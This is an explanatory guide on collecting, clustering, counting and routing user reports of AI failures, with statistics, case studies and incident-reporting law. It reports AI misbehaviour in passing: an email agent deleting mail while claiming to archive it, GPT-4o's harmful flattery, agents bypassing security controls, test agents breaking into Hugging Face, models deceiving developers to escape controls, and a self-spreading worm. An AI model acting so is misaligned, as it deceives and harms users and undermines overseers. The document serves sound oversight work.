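Wrongly closing a report as a duplicate can do far more harm than missing a duplicate. If staff miss a duplicate, an engineer may waste some hours on a fault that a colleague has already found. If a bot wrongly closes the email user's report, the contract disappears for good when the bin empties on November 4, and the second fault, which mistook a contract for a newsletter, may stay in the product. Even if the match is correct, the report should stay open while the user's mail is still missing. An AI company should let software link reports, but close them only when they are accidental repeats from the same person about the same session.

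### Splitting and merging clusters

Some clusters of reports will cover several faults, as a cluster of the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code would have. Typical signs are reports that start on two different dates, traces with different sequences of tool calls, or a fix that stops only some of the complaints.

Suppose a cluster contains 40 reports of archived mail that has disappeared. An engineer sorts them by the tools the agent called and by date:

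| Reports | What the records show | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Calls to the delete tool, all since October 1 | The system prompt's storage line |
| 11 | Calls to the archive tool, with the messages now in the bin, all since October 6 | An update to the archive tool |
| 5 | No trace | Unknown |

The engineer then tests each explanation on a few sessions. Replaying sessions from the 24 without the storage line should produce fewer deletions. Removing the line should make no difference to the 11, because the agent chose the right tool in those, so the engineer tries the real archive tool on a test account instead. If both explanations hold, the engineer splits the cluster in two. Of the five reports without a trace, any from before October 6 can't be due to the tool update. The others stay linked to both clusters as "possible" until the reporters answer a question.

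Splitting a cluster should leave its old number in place, pointing to the new clusters, so that nobody loses track of a report. It should also remove the links that wrongly grouped the reports, or the next automatic run may put the cluster back together.

If a new report matches a closed cluster but comes from a version that includes the correction, staff should open a new cluster and link it to the old one. The correction may have been incomplete, or another fault may have the same symptom, and a report added to a closed cluster is easy to overlook.

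Two clusters can also share one fault. To check, an engineer makes the smallest change that should remove the suspected cause, then replays saved sessions from both. If the failures stop in both, staff can merge the clusters. A broad safeguard, such as a confirmation step before every deletion, is no use for this check because it would stop the failures in both clusters even if the storage line had caused one and a memory note the other.

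## What the number of reports shows

A cluster of 24 reports about deleted mail could mean 24 failures or 20,000. Its size depends on how often the failure happens, how many people use the product, how many of them notice the failure and how many report it. The developer usually knows only how many people use the product.

### From sessions to reports

Four quantities multiplied together give the number of reports:

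reports = sessions × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a product runs 1,000,000 sessions in a week and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, fail. If users notice 12% of those failures, or 600, and report 1% of the ones they notice, the company receives six reports, about one for every 833 failures.

Very different events can double the count:

| What happened | Sessions | Failure rate | Noticed | Reported | Reports |
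|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 12% | 1% | 6 |
| A release made the model worse | 1,000,000 | 1% | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| A news story led more people to report | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 12% | 2% | 12 |
| The app began to list everything the agent deletes | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 24% | 1% | 12 |
| Twice as many people used the product | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| A release made the model better during a wave of publicity | 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 12% | 4% | 12 |

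The news story doubles the reports without any change in the system. In the last row, reports double while failures fall by half.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of sessions corrects for growth in use. Publicity is harder to recognise, but it will probably increase reports in many clusters at once and bring in complaints about old sessions. A faulty release should increase reports in only a few clusters, and only for sessions on the new version. Staff can check for these differences if every report records when the failure happened and when the person filed it.

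Small counts also vary by chance. If a cluster averages 6 reports a week, about 96% of weeks will have between 2 and 11, so chance alone can explain a rise from 4 to 9.

Users also notice some kinds of failure more often than others, so the size of a cluster of reports is a poor guide to its importance. One fault might put Thai characters into English answers and another might add made-up references, each 5,000 times a week. If users notice 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second, and report 1% of what they notice, the company gets 45 reports about the Thai characters and two or three about the references.

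### How many failures users notice

The 12% used above is the best available figure for how often users notice failures. It comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used language models to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

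The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 12% of the failed conversations the failure was visible, because the user corrected the model, complained, repeated the request or reacted in some other way. In 79% it was invisible, because the user gave no sign of a problem. In the remaining 9% the user caught one problem and missed another. Typical invisible failures were a wrong answer that the user accepted because it sounded certain, and a competent answer to a slightly different question.

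The labels are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Three models tagged the conversations for signs such as frustration or self-contradiction, and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged each conversation from its tags alone. In a test on 10,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict as Opus 94% of the time. However, two models given the same tags are likely to agree, and their agreement fell to 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Both figures measure agreement between models, not agreement with people.

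Users may notice a failure without mentioning it. The most common pattern in the study was the "walkaway", in which the user stops before getting what they came for. If someone saw at once that an answer was useless and closed the window, the failure would count as invisible. In 63% of conversations the user wrote only one message, and so had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. If users notice half of all failures, the 5,000 in the example produce 25 reports instead of six, which is still only one for every 200 failures.

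Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations to check whether their results still held. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, though one of the tested models also judged the answers. The result on visibility is much less informative, because no user saw the new answers or could have reacted to them.

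Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and a mistake is obvious when the program doesn't run. In creative writing, the more typical failure was an answer that missed what the user wanted without any visible sign. A company that gets many complaints from programmers and few from novelists should therefore not conclude that its model writes better fiction than code.

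### What people remember and post

Failures by agents are even harder to notice, because agents do much of their work where the user isn't looking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The 4,367 posts it found described 6,623 such failures, which the study sorted into 23 kinds. The study then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the kinds, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable they were.

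Participants tended to rate the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking were among the severe kinds they expected people to miss, while they rated needless requests for permission as mild and obvious. These ratings are opinions about noticing, not measurements of it, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Still, if the opinions are roughly right, a reporting channel will mostly collect the less serious failures.

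Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. How often people recalled a kind had no relation to how many said they had experienced it when shown a scenario (correlation −0.06). How often it appeared on Reddit had no relation either (0.03). An agent giving in to the user against the evidence made up 1.4% of the failures on Reddit, though 15 of the 17 people asked had experienced it. Exposure of private information made up 2.5%, though only one of 14 had experienced it. Presumably people are more likely to post about a leak because it is more alarming than an agent that agrees too readily.

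The survey also misses some failures, because participants could recall only those they had noticed. This may partly explain why they reported the more noticeable kinds more often (0.46). Most participants were heavy users, and 45% worked in software engineering.

Scenarios did help people remember, so a company could supplement its reports by showing a random sample of users a few short examples and asking whether anything similar had happened to them in the past month. This would reach people who noticed a failure and never reported it, though it would not uncover failures that users didn't notice. People have little reason to look for a reporting form when they can easily repair the damage themselves. One participant, for example, had thrown away an agent's changes, redone the work by hand and rated the episode only "slightly serious".

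### Aggregated individual reporting

Reports can still reveal patterns that no single reporter could see. Dai and colleagues call a mechanism built for this purpose *aggregated individual reporting* and define it by three components. People affected by one particular system report their own experiences with it. Whoever runs the mechanism combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves. Some findings then lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version of the system.

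Many channels have only the first component. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to answer it. Academics have found troubling patterns in the collected complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. By contrast, Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and could show that people who did not speak English got more than their share of videos they regretted watching, which no single viewer could have known.

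Organisations other than the developer can also run the reporting mechanism. For example, a hospital can collect clinicians' reports about software that writes up appointments. If the reports show that the software tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital can warn its doctors immediately and inform the developer. The developer can correct the fault, and it knows what it changed, when it did so and how many sessions there were. But it can also ignore the findings or keep them to itself.

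The third component is easy to neglect. A company that has not decided what result would make it act can always find a reason to wait for more reports. Companies also need a way to tell a real pattern from noise.

### A test that compares shares

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether a group makes up too large a share of the reports. The paper considers groups of people, such as applicants of one race at a bank, but the same calculation works for users of one version of a system or one language. One of the paper's two methods resembles a series of bets.

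Suppose 10% of the email agent's users have the phone app. If they experienced failures as often as other users and reported them as readily, about 10% of the reports would come from them. The company first chooses a factor β, which sets how large an excess it is willing to ignore. With β = 1.5, it then tests whether phone users' true share of reports is above 15%.

The software keeps a score that starts at 1. After each report, it multiplies the score by

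1 + λ(*x* − 0.15),

where *x* is 1 for a report from a phone and 0 for any other, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to bet. The method adjusts λ as reports arrive, but a fixed λ of 1 shows how it works. A report from a phone then multiplies the score by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If exactly 15% of reports come from phones, the average multiplier is

0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1,

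so the score has no tendency to grow. If the share is lower, the score tends to shrink. In either case, a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the score *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 20. If the company tests 20 groups at once, it divides the risk among them, and the threshold rises to 400.

After 40 reports, 16 of them from phones, the score would be about 381. One more report from a phone would raise it to about 705 and set off the alarm. Because the guarantee covers the entire test, staff can check the score after every report. An ordinary significance test repeated every day would eventually give a false alarm.

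The test assumes that the company knows each group's share of users. It also assumes that the reports are independent draws from a stable mixture, although the paper discusses how to relax this. An organised campaign would violate independence, as would one person filing 30 times.

The third assumption concerns how readily people report. Dai and colleagues divide the rate at which a group reports by the rate at which it suffers harm. If this ratio is at most *b* times the average for all users, a group that exceeds the threshold has a true risk of at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, for example, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But if the phone app has a more prominent report button and its users report twice as readily as average, then *b* = 2, and the alarm at β = 1.5 shows only that their risk is at least 0.75 times the average, so the phone app might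 even be the better version. The company can't calculate *b* from the reports, so it has to estimate it in some other way.

Comparing groups' shares of reports has an advantage over counting reports, because a news story that doubles reporting by everyone leaves every group's share unchanged. A story that mainly reaches phone users would still distort the result. When a large group and a small group have the same relative excess of reports, the method detects the large group's excess sooner, so speakers of a rarely used language would be among the last to trigger an alarm.

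The researchers tried the test on real mortgage applications with simulated complaints, looking for groups in which lenders refused unusually many financially healthy applicants. At β = 1.2, the test needed 403 to 638 complaints on average, depending on who the researchers assumed would complain, and the first group it flagged had a true risk about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average. At β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. A company that receives six reports a week would wait more than a year for even 403. For most AI products, this test therefore suits broad comparisons with hundreds of reports, not single clusters.

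### How vaccine monitoring uses baselines

The United States has collected reports of possible vaccine side effects for decades in its Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. Patients can report voluntarily, while manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because some people would have developed the problem anyway. Analysts therefore check whether a particular event is reported after a particular vaccine more often than expected from a baseline.

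Dai and colleagues cite a published benchmark of at most two cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, per million doses. At that rate, one would expect no more than 20 cases after ten million doses. If 80 reports came in, under-reporting could not explain the excess, since it can only make the count too low. Duplicates and wrong diagnoses could, so someone would have to check the cases. Dai and colleagues also warn that such benchmarks depend on how readily people report.

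In their own test, Dai and colleagues instead used each group's share of the people vaccinated against COVID-19 as the baseline. They replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived. With β = 2 and 29 groups by age and sex, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, around the time the vaccines were first authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds. Later studies confirmed that young men were at particular risk. The researchers knew to look for myocarditis because they had the benefit of hindsight. In early 2021, that suspicion came from doctors who had described individual cases.

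Vaccine researchers can compare reports of myocarditis with its rate in unvaccinated people. AI developers rarely have such a baseline, because failures like an agent deleting a user's mail don't happen without the agent. The nearest equivalent is the number of reports per million sessions on the previous version. A better comparison is to give a random half of users the new version while the rest keep the old one, so that both groups see the same news and the same report button. Even so, the new version may change what share of failures people notice. If it explains its mistakes more confidently than the old one, for example, reports could fall while failures rise.

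The purpose of an alarm is also clearer in the vaccine system. An unusual pattern leads to further study of that vaccine and side effect, and a decision on the vaccine comes later.

### How many false alarms to expect

Now suppose the company has 500 clusters and checks each one every week against its usual number of reports. It raises an alarm when chance alone would produce so many reports only once in a thousand checks. The company makes 500 × 52 = 26,000 checks a year, so it should expect about 26 false alarms a year even if nothing in the product changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is about 39%.

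Reports in a real tracker also arrive in bursts, for instance when one user's post prompts others to complain, so the true number would probably be higher.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% would require a threshold of about two in a million for each check. For a cluster that averages six reports a week, this raises the alarm level from 16 reports to 21. If the failure rate doubles, raising the average to 12, the looser alarm would go off in about one week in six, and the stricter one in about one week in 86.

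Adding up several weeks of reports works better. Over four weeks the company would expect 24 reports from this cluster, and a doubled failure rate would bring about 48. If the rate had not changed, chance would produce that many in only about one four-week period in 100,000. Adding up the weeks can delay detection by up to four weeks, which is fine for wordy answers but far too long for lost mail.

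### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of complaints leading a company to withdraw a model, no count of the complaints was published. An update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made it flattering. The update reached all users on April 25, 2025, and people immediately began to post examples. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a Reddit user who wrote that ChatGPT had praised them for stopping their medication. Another user said they had saved a toaster by steering a runaway trolley into several animals, and ChatGPT replied that they had prioritised what mattered most to them. Fortune reported a screenshot in which the model warmly encouraged someone who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet".

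The results of OpenAI's tests and live comparison before the release had been favorable. Users who tried the version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, according to a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for a model's flattery of its users. But the investigation cites three employees who remembered that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy.

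Users who enjoyed GPT‑4o's compliments did not notice a failure, so the fault looked like an improvement in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and in return visits. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The public posts came from people who had recognised the flattery, many of whom had tested it with absurd ideas, such as a "soggy cereal cafe" that ChatGPT said had potential.

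OpenAI began to withdraw the version on Monday, April 28, three days after the full release. It does not give the number of complaints in either of its two accounts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even 50,000 complaints would have come from only 0.01% of them. OpenAI presumably acted because the examples were consistent and easy to reproduce, and because it could easily restore the previous version.

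The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this of "the last couple of" updates. People had complained about a change from one week to the next, and nobody had compared the March version with a standard of acceptable flattery. A previous version is a convenient baseline, but comparing against it can miss a fault that both versions share.

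The complaints, and the emails that had reached OpenAI's leaders in March, also didn't show how many people were in serious trouble. The New York Times reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. After releasing GPT-5 that August, OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, according to the same article in Khaleej Times. Signs of mania in a chat don't mean that the chatbot caused it, so the two numbers measure different things, but only the sample could give any idea of the scale.

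### When a count justifies investigation or action

An unexpected rise in a cluster is enough to justify an investigation, because a first look takes so little time. If an engineer spends an hour reading traces for each alarm, the 26 false alarms take up 26 hours a year. The engineer should first check ordinary explanations, such as more sessions, a news story, a new report button or one person filing repeatedly.

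If these don't explain the rise, the engineer should look for evidence that doesn't depend on users. In the email case, the engineer could search the logs for deletions that the agent reported as archiving, which would count these failures whether or not anyone had noticed them. For failures that can't be found by searching logs, staff or a language model can examine a random sample of sessions, as far as privacy rules allow. If 10 of 2,000 sampled sessions contain the failure, the rate is about 0.5%, with a plausible range from 0.24% to 0.92%. In a million sessions, that is about 2,400 to 9,200 failures. The company can then estimate how many failures of that kind there are for each report it receives.

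The evidence the company needs depends on the action it is considering. It can undo a recent change after seeing a credible rise and a few convincing traces, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Retraining a model or removing a feature that many people rely on is expensive and may cause new failures, so the company should first confirm the rise with the log search or the sample instead of relying on a count of reports alone.

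A company may need to act even when it receives few reports. At one report per 833 failures, a week with no reports is compatible with as many as 2,500 failures. If a new feature has brought no complaints, the company should check whether users could notice a failure at all.

A single report is enough to justify a safeguard when the harm is grave and the trace or other credible evidence supports the report. Statistics help show whether a failure has become more common, but one confirmed case already shows that the system can cause the harm. If a chatbot has given a suicidal person instructions for suicide, the developer doesn't need to know how often this happens before adding a safeguard. Some of the people harmed may also be unable to report it. The developer should still search the logs afterwards to find out who else needs help.

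## Sending reports to the people who can act

An engineer who has grouped 24 reports about deleted mail still has to get them to someone who can stop the deletions. For an ordinary bug, that is usually the programmer responsible for the faulty code. With an AI system, the fault may lie in training that finished months ago or in an instruction that another company wrote.

### Where the fault probably lies

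The table is for a developer that also runs its own product. Confirming the fault takes longer than the first check, which should take about an hour because it only has to show which team should look next.

| Where the fault may lie | Typical symptom | First check | Likely owner | Fallback owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Flattery, or the same wrong answer in several products | Run the request with a minimal system prompt | Model behaviour team | Research lead for that model |
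| System prompt | New habits from the day someone edited the prompt | Remove the newest lines and run it again | Whoever approves prompt edits | Product lead |
| Product code | Forgetfulness after a pause, or trouble in one app only | Send the same conversation straight to the model | Product engineers | Product lead |
| Serving software | Odd characters, or a sudden rise in bad answers to some requests | Compare failures by server and time | Serving team | Infrastructure lead |
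| Tools and data | The agent made the right call but got a wrong result | Try the tool on a test account | Owner of the tool or data | Product engineers |
| Usage policy | The user objects to a refusal, or to something the system allowed | Read the published policy | Policy writers | A senior manager outside that team |
| A deployer's configuration | Only one company's customers complain | Try the request in the developer's own product | The deployer | The developer's contact for that customer |

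The fallback owner takes the report if the likely owner is away or rejects it. Different faults often have similar symptoms. For example, users could easily have mistaken the caching bug in Claude Code for a less capable model.

A deployer needs a version of the table in which the model's developer owns the training and serving rows. At the email company, the trace showed that the archive tool wasn't the cause, and removing the storage line from the system prompt cut the deletions from 12 to 2 in 100 replays. The report therefore goes to the person who approves prompt edits, with the product lead as fallback.

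The remaining 2 deletions in 100 may come from the model, so the email company opens a linked case for the model's developer. Someone also has to find out why a contract turned up among the newsletters. Either the agent chose a poor search, for all mail from certain senders, or it searched for newsletters and the search tool wrongly returned a contract. One report has now produced three cases, which may have three owners. Support staff look after the user throughout, because the user needs the contract by Friday whoever is responsible.

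### Why the reporter should not choose the component

Many bug forms include a menu of components, but reporters in the open-source survey often could not tell which component was at fault. Bettenburg and colleagues did not ask developers about reports assigned to the wrong person because they considered reporters to have little influence over who is assigned a report.

Working for the company doesn't seem to help people much in getting a report to the right person. In *Not My Bug!* (2011), Guo, Zimmermann and two colleagues studied how reports about Windows Vista moved between the project's 2,000 or so engineers. Reports from Microsoft employees trying out early versions changed hands most often, 3.14 times on average, compared with 2.4 for bugs found by component and system tests. One of the researchers, a Microsoft employee, had once struggled to work out which component to file an Office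 bug under.

An engineer in the study explained that when someone clicks a button and the program crashes, the report goes to the button's owner, even though the crash began in a layer underneath. In an AI product, the chat window is the equivalent of the button, and most users would presumably blame "the AI". A menu offering "model", "memory" and "tool" would make users guess, and staff would then have to correct the guesses.

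### What bug trackers show about reassignment

Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, in *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (2009), analysed 445,000 reports from Eclipse and Mozilla. They call a reassignment a "toss". Among reports that developers had fixed and someone had verified, the number of developers who held each one was as follows:

| Developers who held the report | Eclipse | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
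| One | 56% | 63% |
| Two | 28% | 22% |
| Three or more | 16% | 15% |

Reassigning a bug report to another developer took 50 days on average. Most of that was presumably waiting, since even the first action on a new report took 17 days at Eclipse and 26 at Mozilla. Jeong and colleagues note that commercial companies might assign reports faster because they have staff whose job is to classify them.

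They also built a model that recommends who should get a report next. If a report went from A to B to C to D, and D fixed it, the model records that A, B and C all held something D could fix. From all past reports, it calculates how often each developer's reports ended up with each fixer. If three reports passed through C, and D fixed two of them, the model gives D a 67% chance of being the right person for C's next one. It assumes that only the current holder matters, not earlier ones.

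On later reports, following these recommendations cut Mozilla paths of nine steps to about 2.5. But between 30% and 40% of searches failed because the eventual fixer was not among the people the model could suggest, and for reports with short paths, the recommendations saved little or even added a step.

Guo and Zimmermann object that the shortest path may leave out someone who was needed. At Microsoft, reports were most often reassigned because people were still looking for the cause. The median Vista report changed hands twice, and engineers in a follow-up survey judged only 17.6% of reassignments harmful on average. Among reports that went back to an earlier holder, those that bounced once between two people at the start were 11% more likely than average to end in a fix, and those that did so at the end were 4% less likely. Early on, the first engineer was often asking a tester for better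 steps to reproduce the bug, while late returns tended to be arguments about whether to fix it.

Researchers have tried since the mid-2000s to automate the first assignment by training programs on old reports. According to Jeong and colleagues, such programs typically put the right developer first about 30% of the time and among their first five suggestions 60% to 70% of the time. With one method, adding the record of past tosses raised the chance that the first two suggestions included the right person from 33% to 56% at Mozilla, but only from 44% to 45% at Eclipse. *Automated highly accurate bug assignment using machine learning*, from 2012, found accuracy of up to 86% on 856,259 reports from the same two projects.

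All these figures predate language models, and the task was different. The programs chose among more than a thousand people, mostly from the words of the report, while an AI company chooses among perhaps seven teams and also has a trace. A language model can read the trace and ought to do better, but a company should check this on its own closed cases by comparing the model's first suggestion with the team that eventually corrected the fault. It should not treat the first team to receive the report as the correct answer, because the model would then learn the company's old mistakes. Staff should also see the evidence before the suggestion, since the engineers at Westermo found that a plausible but wrong diagnosis kept influencing them.

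### One owner, few transfers and a default

Some Vista teams passed reports back and forth so often that engineers called it "bug pong". In one case, someone sent a report back the day after receiving it, writing "Dunno who gets this one, but it's not me". A fourth person eventually fixed the bug.

A report needs one named owner at all times, who stays responsible until the next person accepts it. If a report is assigned only to a team, everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The person handing it over should write down which checks they ran and what these ruled out, so that the next owner doesn't repeat them. Guo and Zimmermann suggest assigning reports to components or keywords so that more people see them, though they concede this may weaken accountability. A company can let any number of people follow a report as long as one of them owns it.

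The number of transfers also needs a limit. Suppose each assignment has a 60% chance of reaching the right team. The chance that a report is still in the wrong place after *k* assignments is then 0.4ᵏ, or 40% after one, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. The first two figures are close to Eclipse's, where 44% of reports needed a second developer and 16% a third. But the calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, and a report that two teams have rejected is probably harder than average to place. After two rejections, the company should have a senior engineer meet with the candidate teams for ten minutes and decide. At Eclipse's rate, about one report in six would need such a meeting. Sending a report back once with a question should not count towards the limit, because early returns seem to help.

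Unclear cases need a default owner. This could be an engineer on a weekly rota, with permission to read traces and run replays, who does the first checks within two working days and then keeps the case or passes it on. The model-training team would be a bad default owner because it would receive everything that anyone found odd. The company should track how many cases the default owner holds and how old they are, since it is easy to leave an unclear case for the next week's engineer.

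### From the user to the model's developer

Each party in the supply chain has a different part of the evidence.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation and its consequences | System prompt, tool calls, versions |
| Deployer | System prompt, tool calls, the user's account, its own releases | Training, the server that handled the request, the developer's experiments |
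| Model's developer | Servers, model changes, and the requests it received if it kept them | The state of the mailbox afterwards, complaints sent to the deployer |

The deployer's system prompt reaches the developer with every request, but the developer may not be allowed to store or read it. Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no record of their requests. If such a customer reports a failure, the developer has only what the customer includes in the report.

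The deployer may send only what its contract with the developer and the user's consent allow. The email user agreed that a redacted copy could go to the model's developer. Often the email company can instead rebuild the case with invented messages, confirm that the agent still deletes them, and send the rebuilt case with the model's exact identifier, the settings, the times and how often the deletion recurs. If the company also sends the request identifiers, the developer can search any records it has without receiving the mail a second time.

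Before reporting to the developer, the email company should remove the storage line from its prompt and repeat the runs. If it reports 12 deletions in 100 runs with that line in place, the developer can fairly answer that the prompt caused most of them. The 2 deletions in 100 runs that still happen without the line are a much better reason for the developer to look at the model.

A contract between developer and deployer can prevent most predictable problems by naming a contact on each side and setting a deadline for the first reply. It should specify whether the developer may train on the evidence and whether the deployer's prompt stays confidential. It should require the developer to tell deployers about faults it finds and changes it makes. Otherwise, twenty deployers may each spend a week investigating a serving fault that the developer already knows about. Small deployers may lack the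 bargaining power to get these terms, so developers would do well to offer them as standard.

Some failures affect several developers' models at once. For example, the same hidden instruction on a web page may mislead agents built on four companies' models, and a user of one product has no reason to tell the other three companies. In software security, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University accepts a single report about a flaw in many companies' products, contacts the companies privately, and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days. An AI equivalent could test a reported failure on other models and send the full details to every developer affected. FLARE-AI's division between technical details for developers and public information for databases would suit this coordinator. It should work with rebuilt cases where possible, so that it doesn't accumulate private conversations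 from every company's users.

### Reports that must leave the company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were behind it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

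According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement (*Article 73*), and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (Article 55).

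| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |
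| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Serious incidents | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
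| Contents | Set out in a draft template; an incomplete first report is allowed | Relevant information and possible corrective measures, on a separate template | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Date, why the event qualifies, and a short description |
| Applies from | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

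Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the reporting duty now starts in December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's (2025) guidance on Article 73 was still a draft in August 2026, and it does not cover general-purpose models. The Commission has published a separate template for those. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, filing a completed template is not an admission of wrongdoing.

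Under the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system in its own work. The email company would be the *provider* of its agent. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and the 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital leaves a report in a queue for ten days, the provider may have only five left. If one toss took 50 days, the average at Eclipse and Mozilla, the report would miss every fixed deadline in the table.

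A provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A company that wants to undo a prompt change immediately should therefore first save the version it is replacing and that version's logs.

The lost contract would almost certainly trigger none of these duties, because a mail assistant isn't on the high-risk list, nobody was hurt, and the messages are still in the bin. A biased hiring tool better shows where a reporting channel matters for Article 73. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, under the draft guidance, infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they are large-scale. A single rejected applicant can't show the scale of an infringement, so a provider would probably discover its duty to report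 only by grouping complaints.

California's definition is much narrower than the EU's. It covers deaths and injuries due to stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide would probably not qualify, and the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was injured, might not either.

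*New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes the state's 72-hour limit as stricter than what European developers face at home. This is true for most incidents, but Article 73 will allow only two days when critical infrastructure fails.

Members of the public can use some official channels too. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so users have no guarantee that an official will read theirs. In the EU, people can complain to a market surveillance authority if they believe someone has broken the AI Act, and the 2026 amendments let the AI Office act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. Companies should link to whichever of these channels applies in their reporting forms, and should tell users plainly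 that a report to the company does not automatically go to the authorities.

### Beyond the largest models

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote in October in response to New York's law. They consider the law an important step but argue that it is too narrow, because it identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training, while many agents run on smaller models that anyone can download. Their most alarming example is a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm adapted its strategy from one device to the next.

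The memo makes five arguments:

- Regulators should judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, because thresholds for computing power cannot account for agents.
- Reporting should cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of a downloadable model can't observe what happens on other people's machines.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and no reliable method exists to minimise this.
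- Without standards for reports and for the analysis that follows, disclosures will be unreliable.
- New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, so the state should make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

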